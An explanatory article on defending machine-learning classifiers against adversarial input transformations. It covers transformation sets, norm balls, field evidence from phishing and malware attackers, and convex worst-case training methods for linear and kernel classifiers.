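# Defending classifiers against adversarially chosen input transformations, inside and outside a fixed set

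## What it means to withstand chosen input changes

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels an email as spam or legitimate, and a digit reader labels a small image with a number from 0 to 9. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples, then run it on unlabelled inputs. Adversarial robustness is the study of what happens when some of those unlabelled inputs come from someone who wants the classifier to be wrong. For example, a spammer might misspell a word that the filter relies on, or a malware writer might pad a program with instructions that never run. The email still advertises and the malware still does its damage, so the correct label has not changed, and a changed prediction is a mistake.

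Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, distinguish evasion, in which the attacker controls only the input to an already trained classifier, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. One family of defences against evasion specifies the changes an attacker might make, then trains the classifier on the most damaging of them for each example. Such a defence can protect against the specified changes, but how much it protects against any others is a separate and harder question.

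### Scores, costs and the transformation set

Given an input x, most classifiers compute a score f(x, y) for every candidate label y and predict the label with the highest score. For example, a digit classifier might give an image of a 4 a score of 3.1 for "4", 2.6 for "9", and lower scores for the other digits. It predicts 4, and an attacker has to eliminate the 0.5 lead to change that prediction.

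Each prediction receives a penalty, which in the simplest case is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training usually minimises the loss instead, a substitute for the penalty that varies smoothly enough for an optimiser to work with.

The transformation set, written S, contains the input changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. Each member s turns an input x into an altered input s(x), for example by rotating an image 7 degrees or replacing "Viagra" with "V1agra". In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues let S differ from one example to the next, because a change that preserves one example's label may alter another's. In their examples, a 6 that turns too far becomes a 9, and one substitution and one insertion convert "Viagra" into "diagram". Mirroring preserves a 0 or an 8 but not a 2. A defender who puts a change into S therefore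 assumes that it leaves the true label unchanged.

Teo and colleagues then define the worst-case cost of a classifier f on an input x with true label y. Leaving out one refinement, it is

$$C(x,y,f)=\sup_{s\in S}\ \Delta\big(y,\ \bar y(s(x))\big)$$

where ȳ(s(x)) is the label predicted for the altered input and Δ is the cost of predicting that label when the truth is y. The symbol "sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no value in a collection exceeds. For a finite list it is simply the maximum. The two differ only for some infinite collections: the angles strictly below 10 degrees have no largest member, but their supremum is 10. With costs of 0 and 1, C equals 1 if any member of S fools the classifier and 0 if none does. (The refinement lets Δ depend on s as well, so that a designer can charge little for an error on a photograph too overexposed for anyone to label.)

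The worst-case loss is likewise the largest loss on any version of the example that S allows. The inner maximisation is the search for the transformation that produces this loss.

The formula assumes that the attacker always finds the best available change, regardless of the attacker's actual skill or knowledge. Real attackers may do worse, but a defender would be unwise to count on that. According to Biggio and Roli, an attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can train a substitute on similar data and attack the substitute, and the original often misclassifies the resulting inputs too.

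### Average case and worst case

In one experiment Teo and colleagues used 20 transformations of handwritten digits: shifts by one or two pixels, rotations by 10 degrees either way, and slight rescaling and shearing. Imagine a classifier that is right on 19 of the 20 versions of every test image. It scores 95% if the version is picked at random, but 0% if an attacker picks it, because the attacker can always send the version that fails, even if that version differs from image to image. Now imagine a second classifier that is right on all 20 versions of 70% of the images and on half the versions of the rest. It scores 85% under random changes, which is lower than the first classifier, but 70% under chosen changes, which is much higher.

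A tester can try all 20 versions, but realistic sets are far larger, and random testing may find no failures if only a tiny fraction of the versions fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared random and computed changes on digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. Changes computed to fool the same network caused errors on every image, with an average size of only 0.065. The search ran until each image failed, so the surprising result was the small size of the changes, not the 100% error rate.

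The weakness arises partly because many small input changes can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced it mainly to the nearly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Suppose the lead of "4" over "9" is a weighted sum of an image's 784 pixels, each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.03 (leaving aside pixels already at full black or white). If the attacker changes every pixel in the harmful direction, the lead falls by 784 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 2.4, which is more than enough to erase a lead of 0.5. If changes of the same size have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the lead typically moves by only about 0.08.

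Spam filters had shown the same gap a decade earlier. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, on a collection with 481 spam messages. With the lowest of their three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the spams as originally written. When a simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each message, picking those that counted most towards "legitimate", the filter missed all 481. A second filter, designed for exactly this spammer, missed 93, but its design relied on knowing the spammer's costs and strategy in advance, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

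Because a tester can overlook a transformation that fools the classifier, researchers report several kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the attacks the tester tried. Certified accuracy is the share it gets right with a certificate, a proof that no transformation in S changes the prediction. Some certificates hold only with a stated probability. When they hold with certainty, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified and robust figures.

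A detector for malicious PDF files shows how wide that gap can be. Its designers, Šrndić and Laskov, reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, and suspected that the detector's nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes a stronger method, which computes the slope of the classifier's score with respect to the input and follows it towards the wrong answer. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method on nonlinear PDF detectors and found them vulnerable.

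### A norm ball is also a fixed set

In work on neural networks, S is more often a norm ball, meaning all inputs within a fixed distance of the original, than a set of rotations or word substitutions. A common choice for images allows every pixel to change by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Another limits the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images. The budget is the largest change allowed, whether a radius, an angle or a number of edited words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, includes both the norm and the radius in its definition of an adversarial example, so "robust" has no meaning until both are fixed.

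Adversarial training is the standard way to train a network against such a ball. At each step, a search looks for the most damaging changed inputs, and the network trains on those. The ball contains far more images than anyone could list, but it is still a fixed set, like a list of rotations, so training against it does not mean the network has learned to resist manipulation in general. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a central paper on the method, treats precisely specifying the attacks as the first step towards any guarantee.

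Rotating a handwritten digit by 10 degrees turns some pixels at the edge of the stroke from black to white, a change about 32 times the budget of 8/255. The rotated image lies far outside the ball, so a guarantee for the ball does not cover it. Some protection may carry over in practice, but this has to be measured. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) states that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. An unforeseen attack is a kind of change that the defender did not use in training. Biggio and Roli recount a real example from 2005, when spammers began putting their messages inside attached pictures, where no defence built on word edits could find them.

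Enlarging the ball to cover every possible input change does not work either. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can label that grey image correctly for every digit it might have come from. Globerson and Roweis (2006) faced the same limit in *Nightmare at Test Time*, where the attacker deletes input features such as words or pixels. They had to cap the number of deletions per example because deleting every feature leaves no data to classify.

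### Two meanings of "convex upper bound"

An upper bound on a quantity is any number at least as large as that quantity. Upper bounds are useful when the quantity is hard to compute or minimise, because a small upper bound means the quantity is small too. The phrase "convex upper bound" has different meanings in two parts of this subject.

One concerns training. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys, so an optimiser that keeps going downhill approaches the lowest value. The number of errors is not convex. As the classifier's weights vary, it stays flat and then jumps, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The hinge loss is a convex replacement that does slope. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a score w·x, it equals 1 − y(w·x), or zero if that is negative.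 If y(w·x) is 0.4, the prediction is correct, so the error is 0 and the hinge loss is 0.6. If y(w·x) is −0.5, the error is 1 and the hinge loss is 1.5. The hinge loss is never below the error. Globerson and Roweis take the largest hinge loss over all permitted deletions, which is still convex because a maximum of convex functions is convex. The convex invariance loss of Teo and colleagues extends this to other transformations. It is convex in the scoring function f and gives an upper bound on the worst-case penalty for wrong predictions.

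If a loss is convex in the scoring function, it is also convex in the weights when the scores are linear in the weights. This holds for linear classifiers and for kernel classifiers, which are linear in a transformed version of the input. A neural network's scores are not linear in its weights, so convexity in the scoring function does not carry over to the weights.

The other meaning concerns proof, and applies to a network whose weights no longer change. The network's scores for every version of an input that S allows form a region that is usually too complicated to compute exactly. A convex relaxation is a simpler region that contains all of it and is convex in the geometric sense, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside, as in a disc but not in a crescent. Finding the smallest lead of the correct label anywhere in the simpler region gives an upper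 bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose the true lead never drops below 0.3. If the smallest lead in the relaxed region is 0.1, the prediction is provably safe. If it is −0.2, the proof fails even though the prediction is safe, because the relaxed region includes scores that no permitted input produces. Zhao describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative.

### From spam filters to neural networks

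Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer who is penalised for every change. In 2006, Globerson and Roweis modelled an attacker who deletes the most useful features of each example, so they didn't have to assume how often deletions happen. The convex invariance loss followed in 2007 and covered feature deletion as a special case. Two groups extended this work to neural networks in 2013. Biggio and colleagues came from malware and spam research and wanted to break detectors. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change that would alter a label, expecting objects or backgrounds to change visibly, but the resulting images looked untouched. They named these images adversarial examples. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced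 a fast way to generate them for training. In 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* formulated the problem as finding the classifier that minimises the maximum loss over attacks, a form it traces back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald.

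## Deciding which transformations to defend against

A defender has to choose the transformation set S before training, because the inner maximisation searches only the changes in S. Every change in S should preserve the true label, or training will reward wrong answers. S should also contain the changes that attackers make, and a program must be able to find the worst change in S, or one close to it, for every example at every training step. A larger set covers more attackers, but is also more likely to contain a change that alters the label, and usually takes longer to search.

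### Five ways to write the set

The simplest set is a finite list, such as the 20 digit transformations that Teo and colleagues used. A person can check that a sample of digits still reads correctly under all 20, and a program can find the worst transformation by trying each one. However, a finite list leaves out many similar transformations. This one includes a rotation by 10 degrees but not by 7, and it has no rotation followed by a shift.

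A defender can add combinations, but the list then grows quickly. If an attacker may apply the 20 transformations at most twice, in order, the number of versions of each image is at most

$$1+20+20^2=421$$

which counts the original, the 20 single changes and the 400 ordered pairs. Some pairs coincide, so the true number is lower. A shift right and then up gives the same image as a shift up and then right, for example, although a rotation and a shear generally give different images in different orders. Three applications allow up to 8,421 versions and four allow up to 168,421. Even with 421, a training set of 60,000 images needs about 25 million evaluations for each pass through the data. The pairs also include a rotation by 20 degrees and a shift by four pixels, which nobody looked at when checking the original 20.

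A parametric family replaces the list with a formula that has a few adjustable numbers, such as rotation by any angle from −30 to 30 degrees. It covers more than a list does because it has infinitely many members, but that also makes it impossible to test every one. A program can try the 61 whole-degree angles, but a classifier that is correct at all of them might still fail at 12.5 degrees. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of versions to test. Adding horizontal and vertical shifts of up to three whole pixels in either direction turns 61 versions into 61 × 7 × 7, or 2,989. Whether a 30-degree rotation preserves the label depends on the digit and the handwriting, so someone still has to look at the extremes.

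For text, a common choice is to allow edits to at most K features. In their spam experiments, Teo and colleagues represented an email by its word counts and let the attacker multiply some of these counts:

$$s(x)=x\circ\alpha,\qquad \alpha\in[l,u]^d,\quad l\le 1\le u,\quad \#\{i:\alpha_i\neq 1\}\le K$$

Here d is the number of words in the vocabulary, α holds one multiplier per word, ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the last condition limits the number of multipliers that differ from 1 to at most K. Setting l = 0 and u = 1 gives the feature deletion that Globerson and Roweis studied. An email with 200 different words offers about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of them to change. For a linear classifier, the most damaging transformation is still easy to find because each word contributes to the score separately. A program can rank the possible changes by the damage they do and take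 the top K.

This set leaves out some changes that a spammer could make. Multiplying a count of zero gives zero, so the attacker in this model cannot insert a word that the email lacks, although Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer evaded a filter by adding words. Teo and colleagues finally used K = 10, l = 0.5 and u = 8. With l at 0.5, the attacker also cannot remove a word completely, which a spammer does to "Viagra" by writing "V1agra" instead. Teo and colleagues chose these values because they worked best on a separate tuning collection, and did not base them on a tally of what spammers did.

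Defining a norm ball requires no knowledge of the task, which helps explain its popularity. The same radius applies to every image. Gradient search usually finds very damaging inputs in the ball quickly, though it may miss the worst ones. The main doubts about norm balls are whether every input in the ball keeps its original label and whether the ball includes the transformations an attacker would use.

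A smooth warp bends an image as if it were printed on rubber. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) define one for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from a nearby point of the original, and an arrow records the offset to that point. The attacker chooses the arrows, up to a maximum length in each direction, and the program averages each arrow with its neighbours so that adjacent pixels move together. Each image has about 100,000 adjustable numbers (two per pixel), far too many for a grid search, but gradient search works because the colours vary smoothly enough with the arrows. Kang and colleagues capped the warp at the smallest size that either confused people or pushed the accuracy of an adversarially trained network below 25%.

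A set of smooth warps can include slight changes in handwriting that no rotation reproduces, but it doesn't include adding a sticker or removing a logo. Researchers can also learn a set from examples of natural variation instead of defining it by hand. With either method, someone has to check that the labels are still correct after the inputs are transformed.

### When a permitted change alters the label

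Two changes that are harmless separately may not be harmless together, so checking each change individually is not enough. Replacing the V in "Viagra" with a d gives "diagra", and adding an m to the end gives "Viagram". Most readers would still recognise the drug in either. Both edits together give "diagram", an ordinary word that a filter should not block. A limit of one edit is therefore safe for this word, but two is too many. Rotations also accumulate. Turning a 6 by 10 degrees leaves it readable, but eighteen such turns produce a 9.

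With a norm ball the problem is harder to see, because "every pixel may change by 0.3" gives little idea of what the most altered images look like. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for images inside the ball that people would label differently. They used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a given test digit, their program found the digit of another class that was closest after small rotations and shifts, then altered the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

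Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label that differed from the original. No unaltered digit met this criterion.

| Permitted change | Who made the images | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (26 of 784 on average in successful cases) | Program | 55% |
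| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Researcher | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | Researcher | 88% |

A network with a certificate fared worst. Its designers had proved that it classified at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the program made at this budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. But it matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on the hand-made images only 12%. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the network's answer stays the same under changes within the budget, and some of those changes alter the correct label.

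An undefended network did better on these images. At a budget of 0.3, it agreed with people on 33% of the successful changes, while a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. Only 21 of the 100 automated changes succeeded, so these percentages come from few images. But the pattern was the same at 0.4 and for changes to a few pixels, and the networks that resisted larger changes generally did worse.

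Ordinary testing does not reveal this failure, because robust accuracy is measured against the original label, so an answer of "3" for an image that now looks like a 5 counts as correct. However, Tramèr and colleagues found one warning sign. When they added small rotations and shifts to the training attack, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the pixel budget grew, as expected if the set contains images with contradictory labels.

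It is less certain how much of this applies to photographs. The digit budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are roughly ten and thirteen times the common budget of 8/255. For colour images, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and other work in which 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling small photographs. Both budgets are at least twice 8/255. The digit results are a strong reason to check large budgets with people, but they do not show that 8/255 is too large.

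There is also little hope of replacing the norm with a distance that always respects labels. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One labelled example of each digit would then be enough to classify every new image, by copying the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

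### What attackers are seen to do

To decide which transformations to cover, a defender needs evidence about real attackers, and some of the best comes from phishing. A phishing page imitates a bank or a shop to steal passwords, and some detectors look for pages that resemble a known brand's site but have the wrong address. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages went to human experts because the detector could not classify them confidently.

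Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades. They found no sign that anyone had computed gradients, either in these pages or in a public database of AI incidents, but they stress that they cannot prove that no such attacks occur. The sample might also miss attackers with very good methods, because a page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate would not have reached the experts.

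A larger study also found attackers using simple tricks. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, ran popular detectors on them, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers removed the login form that one stage of a detector needed, and others imitated harmless logos. Many made simpler changes, such as changing a logo's colour or leaving it out, which left detectors that identify brands by their logos with nothing to match. One page wrote "facebook" as "FACEBOOK" in a different font. Ji and colleagues kept only groups of more than 20 similar screenshots, so their data favour tricks that attackers repeat and may leave out rare ones.

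Few of these changes fit in a small norm ball, since removing a logo can change every pixel it occupied by a large amount. But they are easy to list: deleting the logo, recolouring it, changing the case or the font. The pages unlike anything in the training data are a more serious problem, because S describes changes to known examples, and no reasonable S will produce a page that resembles none of them.

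Attackers also have to keep their input useful. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real pages that had got past a company's detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, and most participants easily recognised others as fakes. The correct label is "phishing" in both cases, but a page that fools nobody does little harm. A defender could keep the changes that produce such pages in S but penalise errors on them less, as Teo and colleagues' formulation allows.

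The constraint is stricter for malware because the altered program must still run and do its damage. Many detectors first reduce a program to a list of features, such as which system functions it calls. Switching one feature from 1 to 0 barely changes the list, but if that feature records whether the program sends data over the network, a program that steals data cannot do without it. Pierazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, where the classifier works, from the problem space, where the attacker edits real objects under real constraints. A set of transformations defined only by feature changes may include some that are impossible in a working program and leave out others that are easy to make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*,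 point out that malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it, which can alter many features at once.

Some ad blockers recognise adverts by their appearance, and Kang and colleagues write that advertisers perturb the pixels of their adverts to defeat blockers trained on the previous generation. They cite another paper for this and give no counts, so it is weaker evidence than the phishing data. However, an ad blocker runs on the user's own machine, so an advertiser can install a copy and test adverts against it without limit, which favours precise attacks.

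Other evidence has not changed the picture much. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that academics staged some of them, without malice, against production systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that detect intruders in network traffic. It repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese's earlier work for this and reports no new observations of attackers.

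Whether attackers compute gradients affects how well they search S, not what S should contain. An attacker without gradients can still try many changes and keep whatever works. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who repeatedly changes a file at random and keeps the best result. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on domain knowledge. The field evidence is therefore a stronger reason to choose different transformations than to stop preparing for the worst of them.

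### The argument over small changes

Gilmer and colleagues made the most thorough case against the norm ball as a model of security. They sorted attackers by what they must preserve:

- An attacker may need the altered input to look identical to the original.
- Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to preserve the content, but viewers will put up with cropping or an added border.
- Someone on a banned list who wants to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard may use any disguise that does not look suspicious.
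- A spammer may send anything that delivers the advertisement.
- A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition may show it anything at all.

Most papers on defences assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. This assumption most closely matches a requirement that the changed image look identical to the original. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product whose attackers would face that requirement and found none. An attacker who wants to confuse a self-driving car, for example, could knock over a stop sign more easily than subtly alter it, though papers often used the subtle alteration as their example.

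They also questioned the assumption that an attacker starts from a given input x. Spammers who put their message in a picture draw the whole picture themselves, so there is no original x to transform. An attacker who can choose among unaltered inputs needs no transformation either if the classifier already gets some of them wrong. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, which makes this second attack easier.

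To show what a norm ball leaves out, they tested a well-known MNIST network that had resisted repeated attacks within its ball, which allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They let an attacker change the background freely, but not the stroke or its immediate surroundings. The digits remained legible, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. An attacker who knew nothing about the network and drew a line across the image at a random angle needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

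The argument for using a small norm ball anyway is that research needs a set that everyone can measure. If the radius is small enough, every image in the ball can keep the original image's label without human review, whereas a person has to judge whether a transformation "preserves the content". Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm ball as a toy problem that Goodfellow, one of their co-authors, had helped to introduce because it was easy to evaluate, and they acknowledge that measurable rules made follow-up research easier. Precise rules also helped later researchers show that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers had reported, since it would have been harder to say what counted as refuting a vaguer claim.

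Norm balls are precisely defined but don't cover all attacks. Researchers hoped that solutions for norm balls would carry over to other attacks, but Gilmer and colleagues found that the best ones seemed not to. Even inside the ball, finding the worst change is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows, and measured robust accuracy may be too optimistic. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight to give errors on ordinary test data. He argued that it also matters how easily attackers can find and repeat an error, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the assumed method.

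A set of transformations can be both precise and realistic. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words and designed a classifier to withstand the misspellings. The filter could still fail in other ways, but it defended against transformations that spammers were using at the time.

### Writing and recording the set

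A defender can turn these lessons into a short procedure:

1. Write down what the attacker controls and what the altered input must still do. A spammer controls the whole email, which must still sell something, and a malware author's program must still run.
2. Collect evasion attempts, including cases where the classifier was uncertain, and list the changes they contain. Note separately any attacks that do not start from a known example, because S will not cover them.
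3. Define each change as an operation on the real email, image or program. Give its range, how many changes an attacker may combine, and in what order.
4. Show people the most extreme combinations without the originals, and reduce the budget if they give a different label. Include images that someone has deliberately tried to push into another class. Tramèr and colleagues' researcher succeeded far more often at a budget of 0.4 than their program did.
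5. State how the program will search for the worst member, and whether that search is exact.
6. Date the record, list the known changes that the set omits, and revise it when attackers adopt new ones.

For a digit reader, the record might specify one rotation of up to 15 degrees either way, followed by one shift of up to two pixels horizontally and two vertically. In whole degrees and whole pixels, this gives 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each image, few enough for the program to try them all. The record should also include two limitations: the search skips fractional angles, and the set omits changes of stroke thickness, lines drawn across the digit and marks in the background.

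## Training a linear or kernel classifier on the worst transformation

Once a defender has chosen S, the next step is to train against it. In place of the worst-case cost C, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow, Teo and colleagues minimise the convex invariance loss:

$$l(x,y,f)=\sup_{y'\in\mathcal{Y},\ s\in S}\ \Gamma(y,y')\big(f(s(x),y')-f(s(x),y)\big)+\Delta(y,y',s)$$

The supremum runs over every candidate label y′, including the correct one, and every transformation s in S. The bracket is the amount by which y′ outscores the correct label y on the transformed input, so it is negative when the correct label scores higher. Δ is the penalty for predicting y′. Γ is a nonnegative weight that can give some confusions more importance than others. In the experiments below, Γ is always 1, and Δ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one.

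For example, an image of a 4 might score 3.1 for "4" and 2.6 for "9". Without any transformation, the label "9" gives (2.6 − 3.1) + 1 = 0.5. If rotating the image by 10 degrees changes the scores to 2.4 for "4" and 2.9 for "9", the same label gives (2.9 − 2.4) + 1 = 1.5. The loss is then 1.5, provided no other combination of label and transformation gives more. Setting y′ to the correct label always gives 0, so the loss is never negative. It is 0 only if the correct label scores at least 1 higher than every other label under every transformation in S.

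With two labels, +1 and −1, and a linear score w·x, the formula reduces to the hinge loss on the worst transformation:

$$l=\sup_{s\in S}\ \max\big(0,\ 1-y\,(w\cdot s(x))\big)$$

The quantity y(w·x) is called the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right, and larger when it is right by more.

### Why the loss is convex and bounds the cost

The loss is convex. For a fixed label y′ and transformation s, the expression inside the supremum is a constant plus a multiple of the difference between two scores. If g is the average of two scoring functions f₁ and f₂, then each score under g is the average of the scores under f₁ and f₂, so the expression under g is also the average of its values under f₁ and f₂. Each of those values is at most the corresponding loss, so the expression under g is at most the average of the two losses. This holds for every y′ and s, so it also holds for the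 supremum, which is the loss of g. The same argument works for any other weighting of f₁ and f₂, as convexity requires. It uses no property of S, so S could be an infinite set or a program that generates altered inputs.

The loss is an upper bound on the worst-case cost. For any s in S, let y′ be the label that the classifier predicts for s(x). This label has the highest score, so the bracket and its product with Γ are both nonnegative. The expression is therefore at least Δ(y, y′, s), the cost of that prediction. The loss is at least as large as the expression for every s, so the bound holds.

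With costs of 0 and 1, a loss below 1 on an example means that no transformation in S fools the classifier on it. So if the average loss on the training set is 0.2, the attacker can fool the classifier on at most 20% of the training examples.

### Finding the worst pair and solving again

Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², which discourages large weights. With the ordinary hinge loss, this gives a support vector machine (SVM). The convex invariance loss makes the problem much bigger. In the digit example, each training image has 21 versions (the original and 20 transformations) and nine wrong labels, so there are 189 pairs (s, y′) to consider. If S is infinite, there are infinitely many. Most pairs never matter, however, because some other pair is always worse.

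Constraint generation keeps only the pairs that do matter:

1. Start with zero weights and an empty list of pairs for each training example.
2. For one example, search S and the labels for the pair with the largest value under the current classifier.
3. If that value exceeds everything on the example's list (and zero) by more than a small tolerance, say 0.01, add the pair to the list.
4. After each addition, retrain on the listed pairs alone.
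5. Repeat for every example until a full pass adds nothing.

The stopping rule ensures that the true objective at the final weights is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training on the lists takes each loss as a maximum over fewer pairs than training on all of S, so the minimum objective on the lists cannot be above the true minimum. When the program stops, no pair in S would raise an example's loss by more than 0.01. Teo and colleagues use an existing proof that the running time grows at most with the inverse square of the tolerance. They add that this bound can be improved to the inverse of the tolerance, but omit the details.

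A stochastic version avoids retraining. At step t it takes a single example, finds the worst transformation s\*, and updates the weights. In the two-label linear case, when the worst-case loss is positive, the update is

$$w\leftarrow\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)w+\frac{1}{\lambda t}\,y\,s^*(x)$$

When the worst-case loss is zero, the weights only shrink. The program then scales w back if its length exceeds √(2R₀/λ), where R₀ is the objective at zero weights (1 with these costs). This scaling does not exclude the best classifier, whose penalty alone cannot exceed R₀. The average objective over T steps comes within a constant times (1 + log T)/T of the best achievable, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps shrinks this bound by a factor of about 7.7.

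In both algorithms S appears only in the search for the worst pair. A defender can change the set by replacing that one routine.

### Sorting instead of trying every subset

In the spam set, the attacker may multiply at most K word counts by factors between l and u. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten words out of 1,000, but there is no need to try them all if the classifier is linear.

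The margin is a sum over words, in which word j contributes c = y·wⱼ·xⱼ. Multiplying that word's count by α changes the margin by (α − 1)c, whatever happens to the other words. If c is positive, the most damaging factor is l, which lowers the margin by (1 − l)c. If c is negative, the most damaging factor is u, which lowers the margin by (u − 1)|c|. The program computes this damage for each word, sorts the results and applies the K most damaging changes. Sorting 1,000 numbers takes roughly 10,000 comparisons.

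Suppose a spam email contains three words, with contributions of 3, −1 and 0.5, and the attacker may change one of them.

| Word | Contribution | Margin removed by deletion | Margin removed by scaling between 0.5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills" | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| "meeting" | −1 | none (it rises by 1) | 7 |
| "offer" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The original margin is 2.5, so the hinge loss is 0. The worst deletion removes "pills", which leaves a margin of −0.5 and a loss of 1.5. The worst scaling repeats "meeting" eight times, which leaves a margin of −4.5 and a loss of 5.5.

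The worst-case error is 1 in both cases, because the filter misses the email either way, so the bound is loose by 0.5 under deletion and 4.5 under scaling. If nine emails have a loss of 0 and one has a loss of 5.5, the average is 0.55, which only guarantees that the attacker fools the filter on at most 55% of them, although the true figure is 10%. An optimiser may also reduce one email's loss from 5.5 to 1.5, which prevents no error, instead of correcting the classification of an email close to the boundary.

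### Deletion as a quadratic program

The year before, Globerson and Roweis had trained against deletions in a different way. The difficulty is that training minimises over the weights while the attacker maximises over deletions, and standard solvers do only one or the other. They rewrote the attacker's maximum as a minimum. For a single example with contributions cⱼ, the total of the K largest contributions equals

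$$\min_{z,\,v}\ Kz+\sum_j v_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+v_j\ge c_j,\ \ v_j\ge 0$$

Here z is a threshold, and vⱼ is the amount by which contribution j exceeds it. With K = 1 and contributions of 3, −1 and 0.5, a threshold of 1 gives 1 + 2 = 3, a threshold of 0 gives 0 + 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and a threshold of 4 gives 4. The minimum is 3, which correctly equals the largest contribution. A solver can now choose w, z and v together in a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

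The program needs a separate variable v for every feature of every example. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about 1,000 examples with 1,000 features. The full MNIST training set would need about 47 million of these variables, and the spam collection that Teo and colleagues used would need over 800 million.

Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis removed this obstacle in a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008). Their solver optimises only the weights. At each step it sorts the contributions to find the worst deletions, then computes a plane that touches the total loss at the current weights. Because the loss is convex, it never falls below this plane. The solver then minimises the highest of the planes collected so far, plus the penalty, and repeats from the new weights. The time and memory per step grow linearly with the size of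 the data, and they report convergence within a few hundred steps.

### The norm ball for a linear classifier

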